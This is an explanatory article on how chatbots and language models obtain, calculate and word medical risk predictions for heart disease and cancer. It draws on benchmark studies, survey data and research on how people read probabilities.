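# Chatbots that explain medical risk predictions to patients and relatives: how cancer and heart-disease risk is miscommunicated

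## Risk predictions and the chatbots that explain them

A medical risk prediction is an estimate of the chance that a person will develop a disease within a stated period, such as an 8 in 100 chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Doctors use these estimates to decide whether to offer a patient a cholesterol-lowering drug or invite them for breast scans at a younger age than usual. The estimate comes from a risk model, which is a formula or trained computer program that calculates a probability from facts about the person. Explaining the probability used to be a job for a doctor, nurse or genetic counselor, but chatbots (programs that hold a conversation in everyday language) now do some of it. The person asking may be the patient or a relative who wants to know what the patient's result means for the rest of the family.

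### From facts about a person to a probability

European heart guidelines recommend a model called SCORE2 for apparently healthy people between 40 and 69. It uses a person's age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and region of Europe to calculate a single chance of having a heart attack, having a stroke or dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years. Ferreira Santos and Dores (2026) point out in *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention* that tools of this type are deterministic. They apply a fixed equation, so the same inputs always give the same answer.

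The equation is often short. PREDICT, a heart-risk model that doctors in New Zealand use, is what statisticians call a Cox proportional hazards model, and Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, chose it as a model that people can explain in full. Models of this form calculate

risk over *t* years = 1 − S(*t*)^m

where S(*t*) is the share of people with reference values (a non-smoker with average blood pressure, say) who stay free of the disease for *t* years, and *m* is a multiplier that combines the person's own risk factors. Suppose 95 in 100 reference people stay well for ten years. A smoker with raised blood pressure might have a multiplier of 2, which gives 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. Statisticians get both S and the weights behind *m* by following a large group of people for years and recording who falls ill.

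Several models predict breast cancer risk. The Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool of the US National Cancer Institute, often called the Gail model, uses a woman's age, her race and ethnicity, her age at her first period and at the birth of her first child, any past breast biopsies, and how many of her close female relatives have had the disease. It estimates her risk over the next five years and up to age 90. For a woman in her mid-forties with nothing unusual in her history, these risks are roughly 1% and a little over 10%. Both figures are correct, but she learns very little if a chatbot quotes either one without the period it covers.

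Newer AI models cover hundreds of diseases at once. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on the records of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and tested it unchanged on 1.9 million people in Denmark. Delphi-2M takes in a person's past diagnoses, the age at which each first appeared, and the person's sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. It then estimates a daily rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases, and for death. These rates can be converted into probabilities, so a steady rate of 3 per 100,000 per day comes to about a 10% chance over ten years.

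Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker, HbA1c. It uses a modified version of the design of GPT-2, an early language model related to those behind today's chatbots, but it does not converse. It outputs a set of rates, which a person or another program still has to explain. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) describes another multi-disease model, which uses genetic data as well as health records.

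### Reading the number

Absolute risk is the probability itself. Relative risk is one group's risk divided by another's, and it can sound dramatic even when the absolute risk is small. Increases from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 and from 20 in 100 to 40 in 100 both double the risk, but the first adds 2 cases per 1,000 people and the second adds 200.

A real example comes from Harvard Medical School's *Rare Inherited Genetic Mutation Is One of Strongest Indicators Yet*, which reports that investigators linked a rare inherited variant of a gene called EGFR to a 25-fold increase in lung cancer risk. A carrier who reads only that figure cannot tell how worried to be. If people without the variant had a risk of 1 in 1,000 over some period, carriers would have a risk of 25 in 1,000. If the starting point were 2 in 100, half of all carriers would fall ill. (Both starting points are invented for the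 arithmetic.)

The time horizon is the period a risk figure covers. Someone with a steady 1% risk each year has a 9.6% risk over ten years and a 26% risk over thirty. Real risks rarely hold steady, because most cancers and heart disease become more common with age. A young person can therefore have a tiny ten-year risk and a large lifetime risk.

Model calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the disease occurs. If a model gives 1,000 people a 10% risk, about 100 of them should fall ill within the period it covers. If 200 do, the model's figures are half what they should be, and even a clear explanation will give patients the wrong risk. A model that is well calibrated in one country can be badly calibrated in another, so the developers of SCORE2 adjusted it separately for four groups of European countries.

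A useful model must be well calibrated and also give higher risk figures to people who later fall ill than to those who don't. A model that gave everyone the population average would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't be used to identify who was at higher risk. Delphi-2M distinguished between the two groups moderately well. When it was given two people of the same age and sex, only one of whom later received a diagnosis, it gave that person the higher rate about 76% of the time, averaged over diseases, compared with 50% by chance. For diagnoses ten years ahead, the figure fell to 70%.

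### What 10% means for one person

Suppose a model gives a 58-year-old woman a 10% risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years. This means that among 100 people with the same age, blood pressure and other inputs to the model, about ten will have a heart attack or stroke in that time. The model cannot identify which ten, because its data on all 100 are the same. Her outcome alone cannot show that the prediction was wrong, whether she stays well or has a heart attack. Checking the model's accuracy requires comparing predictions with outcomes for many people given similar risks.

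The group she belongs to depends on the model. If half of those hundred people have a parent who had heart disease young, a second model that takes this into account might give those fifty a risk of 15% and the other fifty a risk of 5%. The average is still 10% and both models are well calibrated, but the woman now has two different figures, and neither is a mistake. Patients who try two online calculators can get different results for the same reason.

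Shmatko and colleagues' results show that a model can accurately predict disease rates in a group while getting most individual diagnoses wrong. They used Delphi-2M to simulate one possible future for each of more than 63,000 people in UK Biobank, based on each person's history up to the age of 60. Across the whole group, the simulated rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 matched the real ones well. But only about 17% of the simulated diagnoses for individuals were correct in the first year, and fewer than 14% were correct twenty years on. Guesses from age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time. The test is strict, because a simulation has to give the right disease in the right year, and a random draw will usually miss even when the underlying probabilities are good. But it measures something close to what many people hope to get from a prediction, which is knowledge of what will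 happen to them, and even a model with excellent calibration cannot provide that.

### One gene or many factors

Some risk comes mostly from a single inherited variant. About seven in ten women with a harmful variant in the gene BRCA1 develop breast cancer by the age of 80, compared with about one in eight American women over a lifetime. A laboratory can test for the variant, usually with a yes-or-no result, and each child of a carrier has a one in two chance of inheriting it. A positive result indicates a probability of cancer rather than a diagnosis, since about three in ten carriers reach 80 without breast cancer.

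Most predictions are different. SCORE2, for example, adds up many modest influences, none of them decisive, and several of them (blood pressure, smoking) can change within months. The result is not inherited. A woman's brother shares some of her genes and perhaps some of her habits, but her SCORE2 risk of 10% is almost no help in working out his, whereas her BRCA1 result would give him a definite reason to consider a test.

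Relatives may confuse many-factor risk scores with single-gene results. They may read a many-factor score as a sign of strong inherited risk, or treat a BRCA1 result as just another risk factor, like diet or exercise. Using the wrong calculator is also harmful. The Gail model, for example, is unsuitable for women who carry a BRCA variant, and a chatbot that used it for one of them would give her a falsely reassuring number that looks precise.

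### Scripted chatbots and language models

Two different kinds of program are called chatbots. A scripted chatbot shows text that people wrote in advance. The user taps a question such as "What does my result mean for my children?" and reads a paragraph that a genetic counselor drafted and colleagues checked. Everyone who takes the same path reads the same words, and the clinic can inspect every sentence before any patient sees it. A user who asks a question that the writers did not foresee gets a stock reply or a phone number.

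The other kind runs on a large language model, or LLM, a program trained on vast amounts of text that writes a new answer each time. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Ferreira Santos and Dores contrast risk equations such as SCORE2, which calculate a risk, with LLMs, which produce language by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. An LLM can therefore respond to a rambling question about a grandmother's cancer and a confusing letter from the hospital. But it can also write "your risk is about 12%" without calculating anything, unless its developers have connected it to a risk calculator through a tool call, in which the LLM sends the inputs to a separate program and receives the result.

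An LLM generates each answer when someone asks, so nobody can read all its answers in advance. Two people with the same result may get different wording, and so may one person who asks twice. Evidence about scripted chatbots therefore transfers poorly to LLMs, and vice versa. Some services combine the two types, using fixed text for the essential facts and an LLM for follow-up questions.

### Where people meet them

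Genetic clinics were early users of scripted chatbots, which explain a test before the patient agrees to it and help carriers tell their relatives about the result. Hospitals can put chatbots in their patient portals, the websites where patients log in to read test results and doctors' notes, sometimes before anyone has called to discuss them. General-purpose chatbots, which were not designed around risk prediction, have by far the largest audience.

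OpenAI first announced a separate space for health conversations in ChatGPT in January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). However, among users with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The version OpenAI launched for adults in the United States on July 23, 2026, therefore lets ChatGPT use a person's health information in any conversation. By default, it asks permission first. Users can connect Apple Health and medical records from US hospital systems, and can add their family history. At launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users could use the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

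Connected records can contain much of what a heart-risk model needs, such as age and cholesterol. But OpenAI does not list a risk calculator among the product's functions, and it warns that the records may be incomplete or out of date. For example, a drug can stay listed after the patient has stopped taking it. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes a similar product, in preview for some US subscribers, who can connect health records and data from wearable devices.

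OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. The survey report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in June 2026 that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Between 20% and 25% gave reasons such as understanding lab results or learning more about a doctor's diagnosis. Of the people who use chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 5% found it unhelpful. In a May survey by KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier.

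None of the eight reasons in the June survey was about predictions of future disease, so the number of people who ask a chatbot about a ten-year risk is unknown. Lab results are probably the closest reason, since people who get a cholesterol reading naturally ask what it means for their heart.

The quality of chatbots' answers matters because some people in Britain rely on them instead of seeing a professional. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 25% of adults had asked a chatbot for health advice in addition to contacting a family doctor or another National Health Service (NHS) service, and 15% had done so instead. Among those who had used AI for health advice, 21% had at some point decided against seeing a professional because of a chatbot's answer. Some of those decisions were surely sensible, but the survey does not show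 which.

Many people ask chatbots about a relative's health. Richardson, Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 health conversations that people had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in January 2026. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* reports that one in seven of the conversations about symptoms and managing a condition was on behalf of somebody else, often a child, an aging parent or a partner with a test result. Questions about symptoms also became more common at night, when clinicians are rarely available.

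### From the calculation to the listener

A chatbot can misinform the 58-year-old woman about her 10% risk at several steps. It first has to obtain the figure from her record or a calculator, and an LLM may instead make up a plausible one. It then has to put 10% into words, and could call it "low" or "worrying". It may explain the estimate's uncertainty well, badly or not at all. She will want to know why her risk is 10%, and the answer may rest on feature attribution, which credits part of the prediction to each input and is easily mistaken for a list of causes. Researchers have measured in trials what people take away from such conversations, which may differ from what the chatbot wrote. She may also trust the answer more or less than it deserves. If she forwards the conversation to her brother, who is a different age and smokes, he may read 10% as his own risk. Later steps don't correct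 an early mistake, so even a clear explanation of the wrong number misinforms both of them.

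## How a chatbot obtains the risk figure, and where it goes wrong

A chatbot can get a risk figure in three ways. Its writers can put the figure in the script, or an LLM can either estimate it from what the user has typed or get it from a calculator through a tool call. A user who reads "about 10%" usually can't tell where the figure came from.

### Figures written into a script

A scripted chatbot that tells BRCA1 carriers that their risk of breast cancer by age 80 is 70% makes no arithmetic errors, but the figure doesn't account for a carrier's current age. A woman who has reached 70 without breast cancer has a much lower risk of developing it by 80. The figure also stays the same until somebody edits the script, even if new research changes the estimate.

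Some chatbots interview the user and sort the answers by fixed rules. Han, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Aegis*, describe a prototype that asks about smoking, family history, exposures at work and symptoms, then rates the user's risk of lung cancer as low, medium or high. An LLM checks that each answer is relevant to the question, and separate code adds up the score. But the categories have no time horizon, and nobody has checked them against which users later develop lung cancer, so "medium" does not correspond to any probability. The developers acknowledge this and warn against using "low" to rule out disease, but users may well do so anyway.

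### LLMs that estimate the risk themselves

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, a newspaper columnist connected ten years of Apple Watch data to an early, wait-listed version of ChatGPT Health and asked it to grade their heart health. It gave an F. The columnist's doctor disagreed and said the risk of a heart attack was very low. ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of fitness, which independent researchers have found is 13% too low on average. When the columnist repeated the question, the grade ranged from F to B, and in some conversations ChatGPT lost track of the columnist's age and sex. Anthropic's Claude gave grades from C to B-. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings, and one person's experience is weak evidence. But neither chatbot used a risk model, so there was no correct grade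 to report.

A better test compares the models' answers with known correct ones. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) used SCORE2 for this purpose. They wrote 30 fictional outpatient notes in Portuguese, translated them into English and gave both versions to 11 LLMs. Each model had to identify the patient's risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the ten-year risk and classify it as low-to-moderate, high or very high. The prompt did not contain the SCORE2 equation or the category thresholds, so the models had to recall them from training. Three cardiologists decided the correct answers.

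The models extracted the standard risk factors from the notes almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 (F1 penalizes both missed and invented items). They were much worse at choosing the final risk category. The researchers measured agreement with the cardiologists by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure counts a two-category error more heavily than a one-category error. The best model, GPT-4o, reached a kappa of 0.69 and chose the right category 67% of the time. The worst, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.40.

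All 11 models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. GPT-4o put patients one category too low in 25% of its answers and one too high in 8%. Underestimates matter more here because the higher categories lead doctors to offer treatment.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers entered the values each model had extracted into the real SCORE2 formula in a spreadsheet for the 20 patients to whom SCORE2 applied.

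| Model | Right category, all 30 patients | Agreement, 20 SCORE2 patients | Same 20, recalculated with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
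| Grok-3 | 53% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42% | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Recalculating the risk nearly eliminated the differences between the models. GPT-5 Nano, which had done little better than chance on these patients, then did as well as GPT-5. So most of the errors arose after the reading, when the models calculated the risk or matched it to a category.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 gave a number for every eligible patient, but in 9 to 13 of each model's 40 answers, the risk category did not match the number. The guideline's "high" category starts at 5% for people in their fifties and sixties, so telling a 60-year-old "6%, low-to-moderate risk" is contradictory.

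Eight doctors classified the same patients. Their pooled agreement with the cardiologists was 0.52, below that of the best models, and individual doctors' agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Six of the models made two-category errors, but none of the doctors did.

The ranking of the models means little, because the test included only 30 patients and the margins of error are wide (0.44 to 0.84 for GPT-4o). All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test gave each model each note only once per language, so it can't show whether a patient who asks twice gets the same answer, which was the columnist's complaint.

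### LLMs that call a calculator

The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to get the figure from a risk calculator. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system of this kind built around QRISK3, the calculator that British guidelines recommend for estimating a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. The system was designed for clinicians, but a chatbot for patients could work the same way.

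Before the conversation begins, the developers give the LLM a short description of each tool: what it does, when to use it, what inputs it needs and what it returns. The tools are the QRISK3 calculator, the research paper behind it, and the heart-disease guideline from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. When a user asks for a patient's risk, the LLM reads the conversation so far and writes either a line of reasoning or a tool call. To get the risk figure, it writes a call to QRISK3 containing the patient's data. Ordinary software runs the calculator and adds the result to the conversation, which the LLM reads before calling another tool or writing its answer. A "source" function shows the user which tool the LLM used and with what inputs. The system can also rerun QRISK3 with one input changed.

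This loop of reasoning and acting is called ReAct. At step *t*, the LLM selects its action *a*ₜ according to π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ is the whole conversation up to that point. A call to the calculator is therefore an LLM output like any other, and the loop does not guarantee that the LLM will make one.

The researchers put 127 questions to the system, which ran on GPT-4, and to GPT-4 without tools. The system answered 126 correctly, compared with 56 for GPT-4 alone. Ten of the questions asked for a patient's risk, and the system got all of them right while GPT-4 alone got none. In ten attempts to list QRISK3's 21 inputs, GPT-4 alone left out at least one every time, and nine of its lists included inputs that QRISK3 does not use, such as asthma. Its training data ended in April 2023, a month before NICE extended risk scoring to people aged 25 to 84, so it kept giving the old starting age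 of 40.

The 99% success rate is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 alone had no calculator, so it was bound to fail the 30 questions that needed one. Most of the other 97 tested whether the system could look things up in two documents. The questions were also clear, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test badly posed ones, which a worried patient is likely to ask.

When requests are vaguer, LLMs may not use the calculator at all. In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models access to a patient database, a search engine and a program for calculations, then set them 118 tasks that described a clinical problem without naming a calculator. Even strong models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.5, had trouble choosing the right calculators, and the models strongly tended not to use the tools for arithmetic.

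A calculator can also be wrong. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the 55 calculators of a widely used test of medical calculation. One was a misspelling ("liver_diease") that kept liver disease from adding points to a patient's score. An LLM's arithmetic errors vary from one answer to the next, but a bug like this affects every patient with the condition, and the output looks normal.

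Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the inputs from patient notes and pass them to calculators that GPT-5.5 had written in advance. Accuracy on 1,100 cases was 87%, compared with 69% when the same small model did both the extraction and the calculation. Of the 146 answers that were still wrong, 80 came from misread inputs and 66 from faults in the calculators or in how they formatted results. In one case, the model did not infer a diagnosis of high cholesterol from a man's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, so his HEART score, which doctors use to assess chest pain, came out as 4 instead of 5.

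### Real hospital documents

Hospital letters are less tidy than fictional notes. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) used the real records of 255 patients at a heart center in Berlin. All of them already had heart disease, and the scores predicted complications: stroke (CHA₂DS₂-VASc), serious bleeding (HAS-BLED) and death after heart surgery (EuroSCORE II). Cardiologists worked out the correct scores from the same records.

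The researchers tested six LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three arrangements. In the simplest, the LLM read the documents and calculated the score itself. In the second, the LLM extracted each component of the score with the help of passages it looked up in the medical literature, and ordinary code calculated the score. The third, which the researchers call the pipeline, also used code for the calculation, but the LLM extracted each component by following detailed instructions written by specialists. One instruction was to infer diabetes from a blood test if the letter did not mention the diagnosis.

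Agreement with the cardiologists on the clinically important categories was again measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It averaged 0.32 for LLMs alone, 0.39 for LLMs with the literature and 0.78 for the pipeline. For the scores that the patients' own doctors had recorded, it was 0.31.

The arrangement that produced the 0.39 result performed poorly even though, like the pipeline, it had reliable code for the calculation. In the SCORE2 test, the real formula fixed most of the errors because the models had already read the notes correctly. Real letters were harder to read correctly, often because a familiar medical word has a special meaning in a particular score. HAS-BLED gives a point for hypertension only if systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) is above 160, but LLMs working alone often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled.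 That extra point can move a patient from 2 to 3, where the high-risk category begins.

Small reading errors add up. LLMs alone got 93% of individual HAS-BLED components right, but the score has nine. If the errors were independent, all nine would be right for only about 52% of patients. At the pipeline's 99.3% accuracy per component, all nine would be right for about 94%.

LLMs still made arithmetic errors on the most complex score, EuroSCORE II. When six LLMs calculated it themselves, five gave totals that matched their own components in fewer than one case in six. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better.

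The comparison with doctors used scores they had recorded during ordinary work, some of which may have been copied from earlier visits. Doctors who calculated the scores carefully would probably have done better. The pipeline has also been tested at only one hospital, with instructions written by that hospital's specialists. Still, a patient's connected records can include letters much like these, and a chatbot that reads them without such instructions is closer to the 0.39 arrangement than to the pipeline, even if it has a perfect calculator.

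### Sending questions to different models

*Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for health professionals that shows a patient's data and estimated diabetes risk in charts beside a chat window. The system separates questions that require a calculation from those that don't. A small language model compares each typed question with a stored set of analytical questions, such as which factors contributed most to this patient's risk. If the match is close enough, another small model (a version of Google's T5) turns the question into a formal command, and the software runs the analysis on the risk model. All other questions go to Claude Haiku, a general-purpose LLM, along with the patient's values, the chart on screen and the last three exchanges.

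This keeps the LLM from doing the calculations, as long as the matching works. An analytical question in unfamiliar words can fall below the threshold and go to Claude, which may write a fluent answer without running any analysis. The user sees these answers in the same window as the calculated ones.

Good routing can't make up for a weak risk model. The diabetes model in this system was right about 73% of the time on a standard dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage in Arizona. Always answering "no diabetes" would have been right about 65% of the time, because that share of the women did not have the disease. The researchers say the model's accuracy was good enough for studying explanations. They tested the system with 30 health professionals, mostly nurses, and no patients. Of the 30, 29 found that the chat helped them understand the predictions.

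### Errors that begin in the conversation

A web calculator has a labeled box for each input, but in a conversation people mention what they remember, in whatever units they know, and leave out things they don't realize are important.

Many people don't know their blood pressure. A chatbot can ask for it, decline to give a risk figure, or fill in a typical value. QRISK3's own website fills in the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnic group, which is reasonable if the user knows about it. An LLM may do the same without saying so. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) list calculating without a required value as a common LLM error. They also found that an LLM can reach a correct final answer despite mistakes in earlier steps. GPT-4o's accuracy on medical calculations fell from 63% to 44% when they checked every step and allowed less rounding.

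In the SCORE2 test, GPT-5 declined to classify patients whose notes did not give their smoking status, while most of the other models classified them anyway. Ferreira Santos and colleagues counted GPT-5's four refusals as wrong answers when calculating accuracy, which is fair for a test in which the model can't ask questions. In a conversation, the model could ask whether the patient smokes, and that would be the right thing to do.

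Mixing up units causes larger errors, but they are easier to catch. American laboratories report cholesterol in milligrams per deciliter and most European ones in millimoles per liter, so 200 in the American system is about 5.2 in the European one. Wang and colleagues give the example of creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Reading micromoles per liter as milligrams per deciliter makes its value almost 90 times too high. Software can reject impossible values like these. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a calculator system that checks units and plausibility and sends suspect inputs back to the LLM for another reading. But the check misses errors that produce plausible values. If a man with a blood pressure of 150 over 90 types "my blood pressure is 90", the chatbot may record 90 as his systolic pressure, which is low but possible and will make his risk look smaller than it is.

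The chatbot may also use the wrong calculator for the person. SCORE2 is not meant for people who have already had a heart attack, or for most people with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol from birth. European guidelines place these patients in a risk category directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly applied SCORE2 to 15% of such cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not use it for 55% of eligible patients. In that test, the disqualifying condition was always in the note. A person chatting at home may not think to mention a stent fitted eight years ago, so the chatbot has to ask before it calculates the risk.

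### From one missing value to the wrong category

For example, a 60-year-old man in Portugal who has never smoked might have a total cholesterol of 6 millimoles per liter, an HDL ("good") cholesterol of 1.3, and a systolic blood pressure of 170. He has not had his blood pressure measured for years, so he gives the chatbot everything else, and it fills in a systolic pressure of 130.

SCORE2's equation has the same form as PREDICT's. For men the reference survival figure is 0.9605, and this man matches the reference values for everything except blood pressure. His real blood pressure gives a multiplier of about 2.0, so his risk before regional adjustment is 1 − 0.9605^2.0, or 7.7%. With a blood pressure of 130, the multiplier is 1.15 and the risk is 4.5%. SCORE2's regional adjustment for Portugal raises these figures to about 11% and 7%.

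At his age, the guideline's "very high" category begins at 10%. His real risk puts him in that category, where the guideline recommends treating his risk factors. The chatbot's figure of 7% puts him in "high", where the guideline advises doctors only to consider treatment. The LLM called the right calculator, the calculator worked correctly, and 7% belongs in the "high" category, so checking those steps would not reveal the error. The man could catch it only if the chatbot tells him that it assumed a blood pressure of 130.

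## How a probability is put into words

A chatbot can take the correct figure from the right calculator and still mislead someone about their risk, because the same probability can sound alarming or trivial depending on the wording. Most of the evidence predates today's chatbots and comes from experiments in which people read a short text or looked at a chart. These experiments show which wordings mislead people, but not how often chatbots use them.

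### "Doubled" or "15 more in 1,000"

Suppose a risk model gives a 55-year-old woman a 1.5% risk of breast cancer over the next five years, then raises it to 3% when she adds that her sister has had the disease. A chatbot could tell her that her risk has doubled, or that it has gone up by 100%. It could also tell her that out of 1,000 women like her, 30 will develop breast cancer in that time instead of 15, or that her chance of staying free of it has fallen from 98.5% to 97%.

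If a woman's risk rises from 1.5% to 3%, a chatbot can correctly say that it "doubled", that it is "15 more in 1,000" or that it is "up by 1.5%". She can't work out her risk from "doubled" because it is a relative figure. "15 more in 1,000" gives the size of the increase but not the total. "Up by 1.5%" is the worst choice because it could mean 1.5 percentage points, which would take her to 3%, or 1.5% of the original figure, which would take her to 1.52%.

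The Making Numbers Meaningful review project collected 316 articles published up to 2020 on communicating health probabilities. It graded the evidence for each format as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that relative figures influence people more than absolute ones. In 14 of 17 findings on what people intended to do, their intentions were stronger when the text gave a relative reduction in risk ("cuts your risk by half") than when it gave the risks before and after, or the difference between them. The other three showed no significant effect.

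Relative risk figures make benefits as well as dangers look bigger. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast screening, which can be described as reducing the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25% or as preventing one death per 1,000 women. A chatbot that describes a drug's benefit in relative terms and its side effects in absolute terms makes the drug look better than it is.

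The same absolute risk can also be presented in different ways. People worried less about a side effect when they read that it affected 10 in 100 people without the drug and 3 more in 100 with it than when they read that it affected 10 in 100 without the drug and 13 in 100 with it. Benda and colleagues rate the evidence for this as moderate.

The project's review of single probabilities, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), found strong evidence that "1 in 33" seems larger and more worrying than "3%" or "3 in 100". Percentages and "in 100" figures seem about the same size. Reading stories about individuals who suffered a side effect also made the side effect seem more likely. A chatbot that illustrates a small risk with an imagined patient who had a heart attack may likewise make a heart attack seem more likely.

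Most of these experiments measured how large or worrying a risk seemed. A format that lowers concern may correct an exaggerated fear or hide a real danger, and the experiments can't always show which. The evidence on understanding is more limited. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found strong evidence in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025) that people calculate differences more easily from figures such as "15 in 1,000" than from percentages or "1 in 67", and that adding a chart helps. Most of the other evidence on understanding differences was weak or insufficient.

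### Three official descriptions of 8%

Chatbots often replace a numerical probability with a word. Wording calibration is how well the strength of a chatbot's words matches the size of the number they describe. It is hard to judge because official scales pair words with numbers differently.

A 60-year-old man with an 8% risk of heart attack or stroke over the next ten years gets a different label on each of three scales. His risk is "common" on the European Commission's scale for drug labels, which Vanderbilt Health summarizes as using that word for side effects that affect between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, a heart attack or stroke is "very unlikely", the term for any probability up to 10%. The European heart guideline classes 8% at his age as "high" risk.

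The scales have different purposes. Drug labels help readers compare side effects, and the climate panel's words describe how likely a statement is to be true. The heart categories help doctors decide whom to treat, so they reflect how serious a heart attack is as well as how probable. An LLM's training data probably includes all three vocabularies, and the LLM can use any of them without technically making a mistake.

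Patients don't follow any of these scales. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret such words. The average interpretation of "common" ranged from 34% to 71% across studies, and that of "rare" from 7% to 21%. If the man interprets "common" as most people do, he will think his 8% risk is several times higher than it is. The lay interpretation of "rare" comes closest to 8%, but on a drug label "rare" means no more than 0.1%.

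Ancker and colleagues found 12 high-quality results on the European terms used on drug labels. Overall, people thought side effects more likely, or worried more about them, when they read the official word than when they read the matching number. In *Words or numbers?* (2014), Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues reached the same conclusion from ten randomized trials.

Vague words may affect decisions even when people interpret them correctly. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets worth up to £2 and described the chance of winning either in the climate panel's words or as a percentage. When the chance was medium or high, people who saw words were willing to sell their tickets for less than people who saw percentages, even if they had translated the words into the right numbers. The finding may not apply to disease risk, because a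 heart attack is very different from a £2 prize and most ten-year disease risks are lower than the chances at which the effect appeared.

### Missing periods, average people and heart age

A listener given a percentage without a time period may assume one. If the man hears only "your risk is 8%", he may take it as a yearly figure and greatly overestimate the danger, or as a lifetime figure and underestimate it.

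The woman with the 3% risk may also remember that about one in eight American women (12.5%) develop breast cancer, and wrongly conclude that she is much safer than average. The two figures aren't comparable, because one in eight is a lifetime risk and hers covers five years. Her risk is about double that of a similar woman whose sister has not had the disease.

There is little research on how people respond to risks given over different time periods. Ancker and colleagues found one good experiment, in which lifetime risks seemed much larger than ten-year risks. The lifetime numbers were in fact larger, which may explain the whole result.

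Comparing a person's risk with the average can help them interpret an unfamiliar number, but the result depends on who is in the comparison group. The man's 8% could be below the average for all men of 60 but well above that for men of 60 who don't smoke and have normal blood pressure. "Average" can also sound like a reason to do nothing, even though the average man of his age may have a risk high enough for doctors to consider treatment.

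Experiments give conflicting results on whether adding the population average to a person's own risk changes how large or worrying that risk seems. Ancker and colleagues counted 15 findings, of which around half showed an effect, though not all in the same direction. In one strong experiment that Benda and colleagues describe, people with the same risk rated a drug's benefit as more important if they read that their risk was above average than if they read that it was below.

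Heart age is another way to avoid an unfamiliar percentage. It is the age at which a person with healthy risk factors would have the same risk as the patient. In an invented example, a 45-year-old smoker has a 4% risk over ten years, and non-smokers with healthy blood pressure and cholesterol typically reach 4% at 57, so the smoker's heart age is 57. If the calculator instead compares the smoker with people who have average risk factors, they may reach 4% at 51, and the heart age drops to 51. Like the F that ChatGPT gave the newspaper columnist's heart, a heart age contains no probability or time horizon. The smoker can't tell from "57" that 96 in 100 people with the same inputs will avoid a heart attack or stroke for the next ten years.

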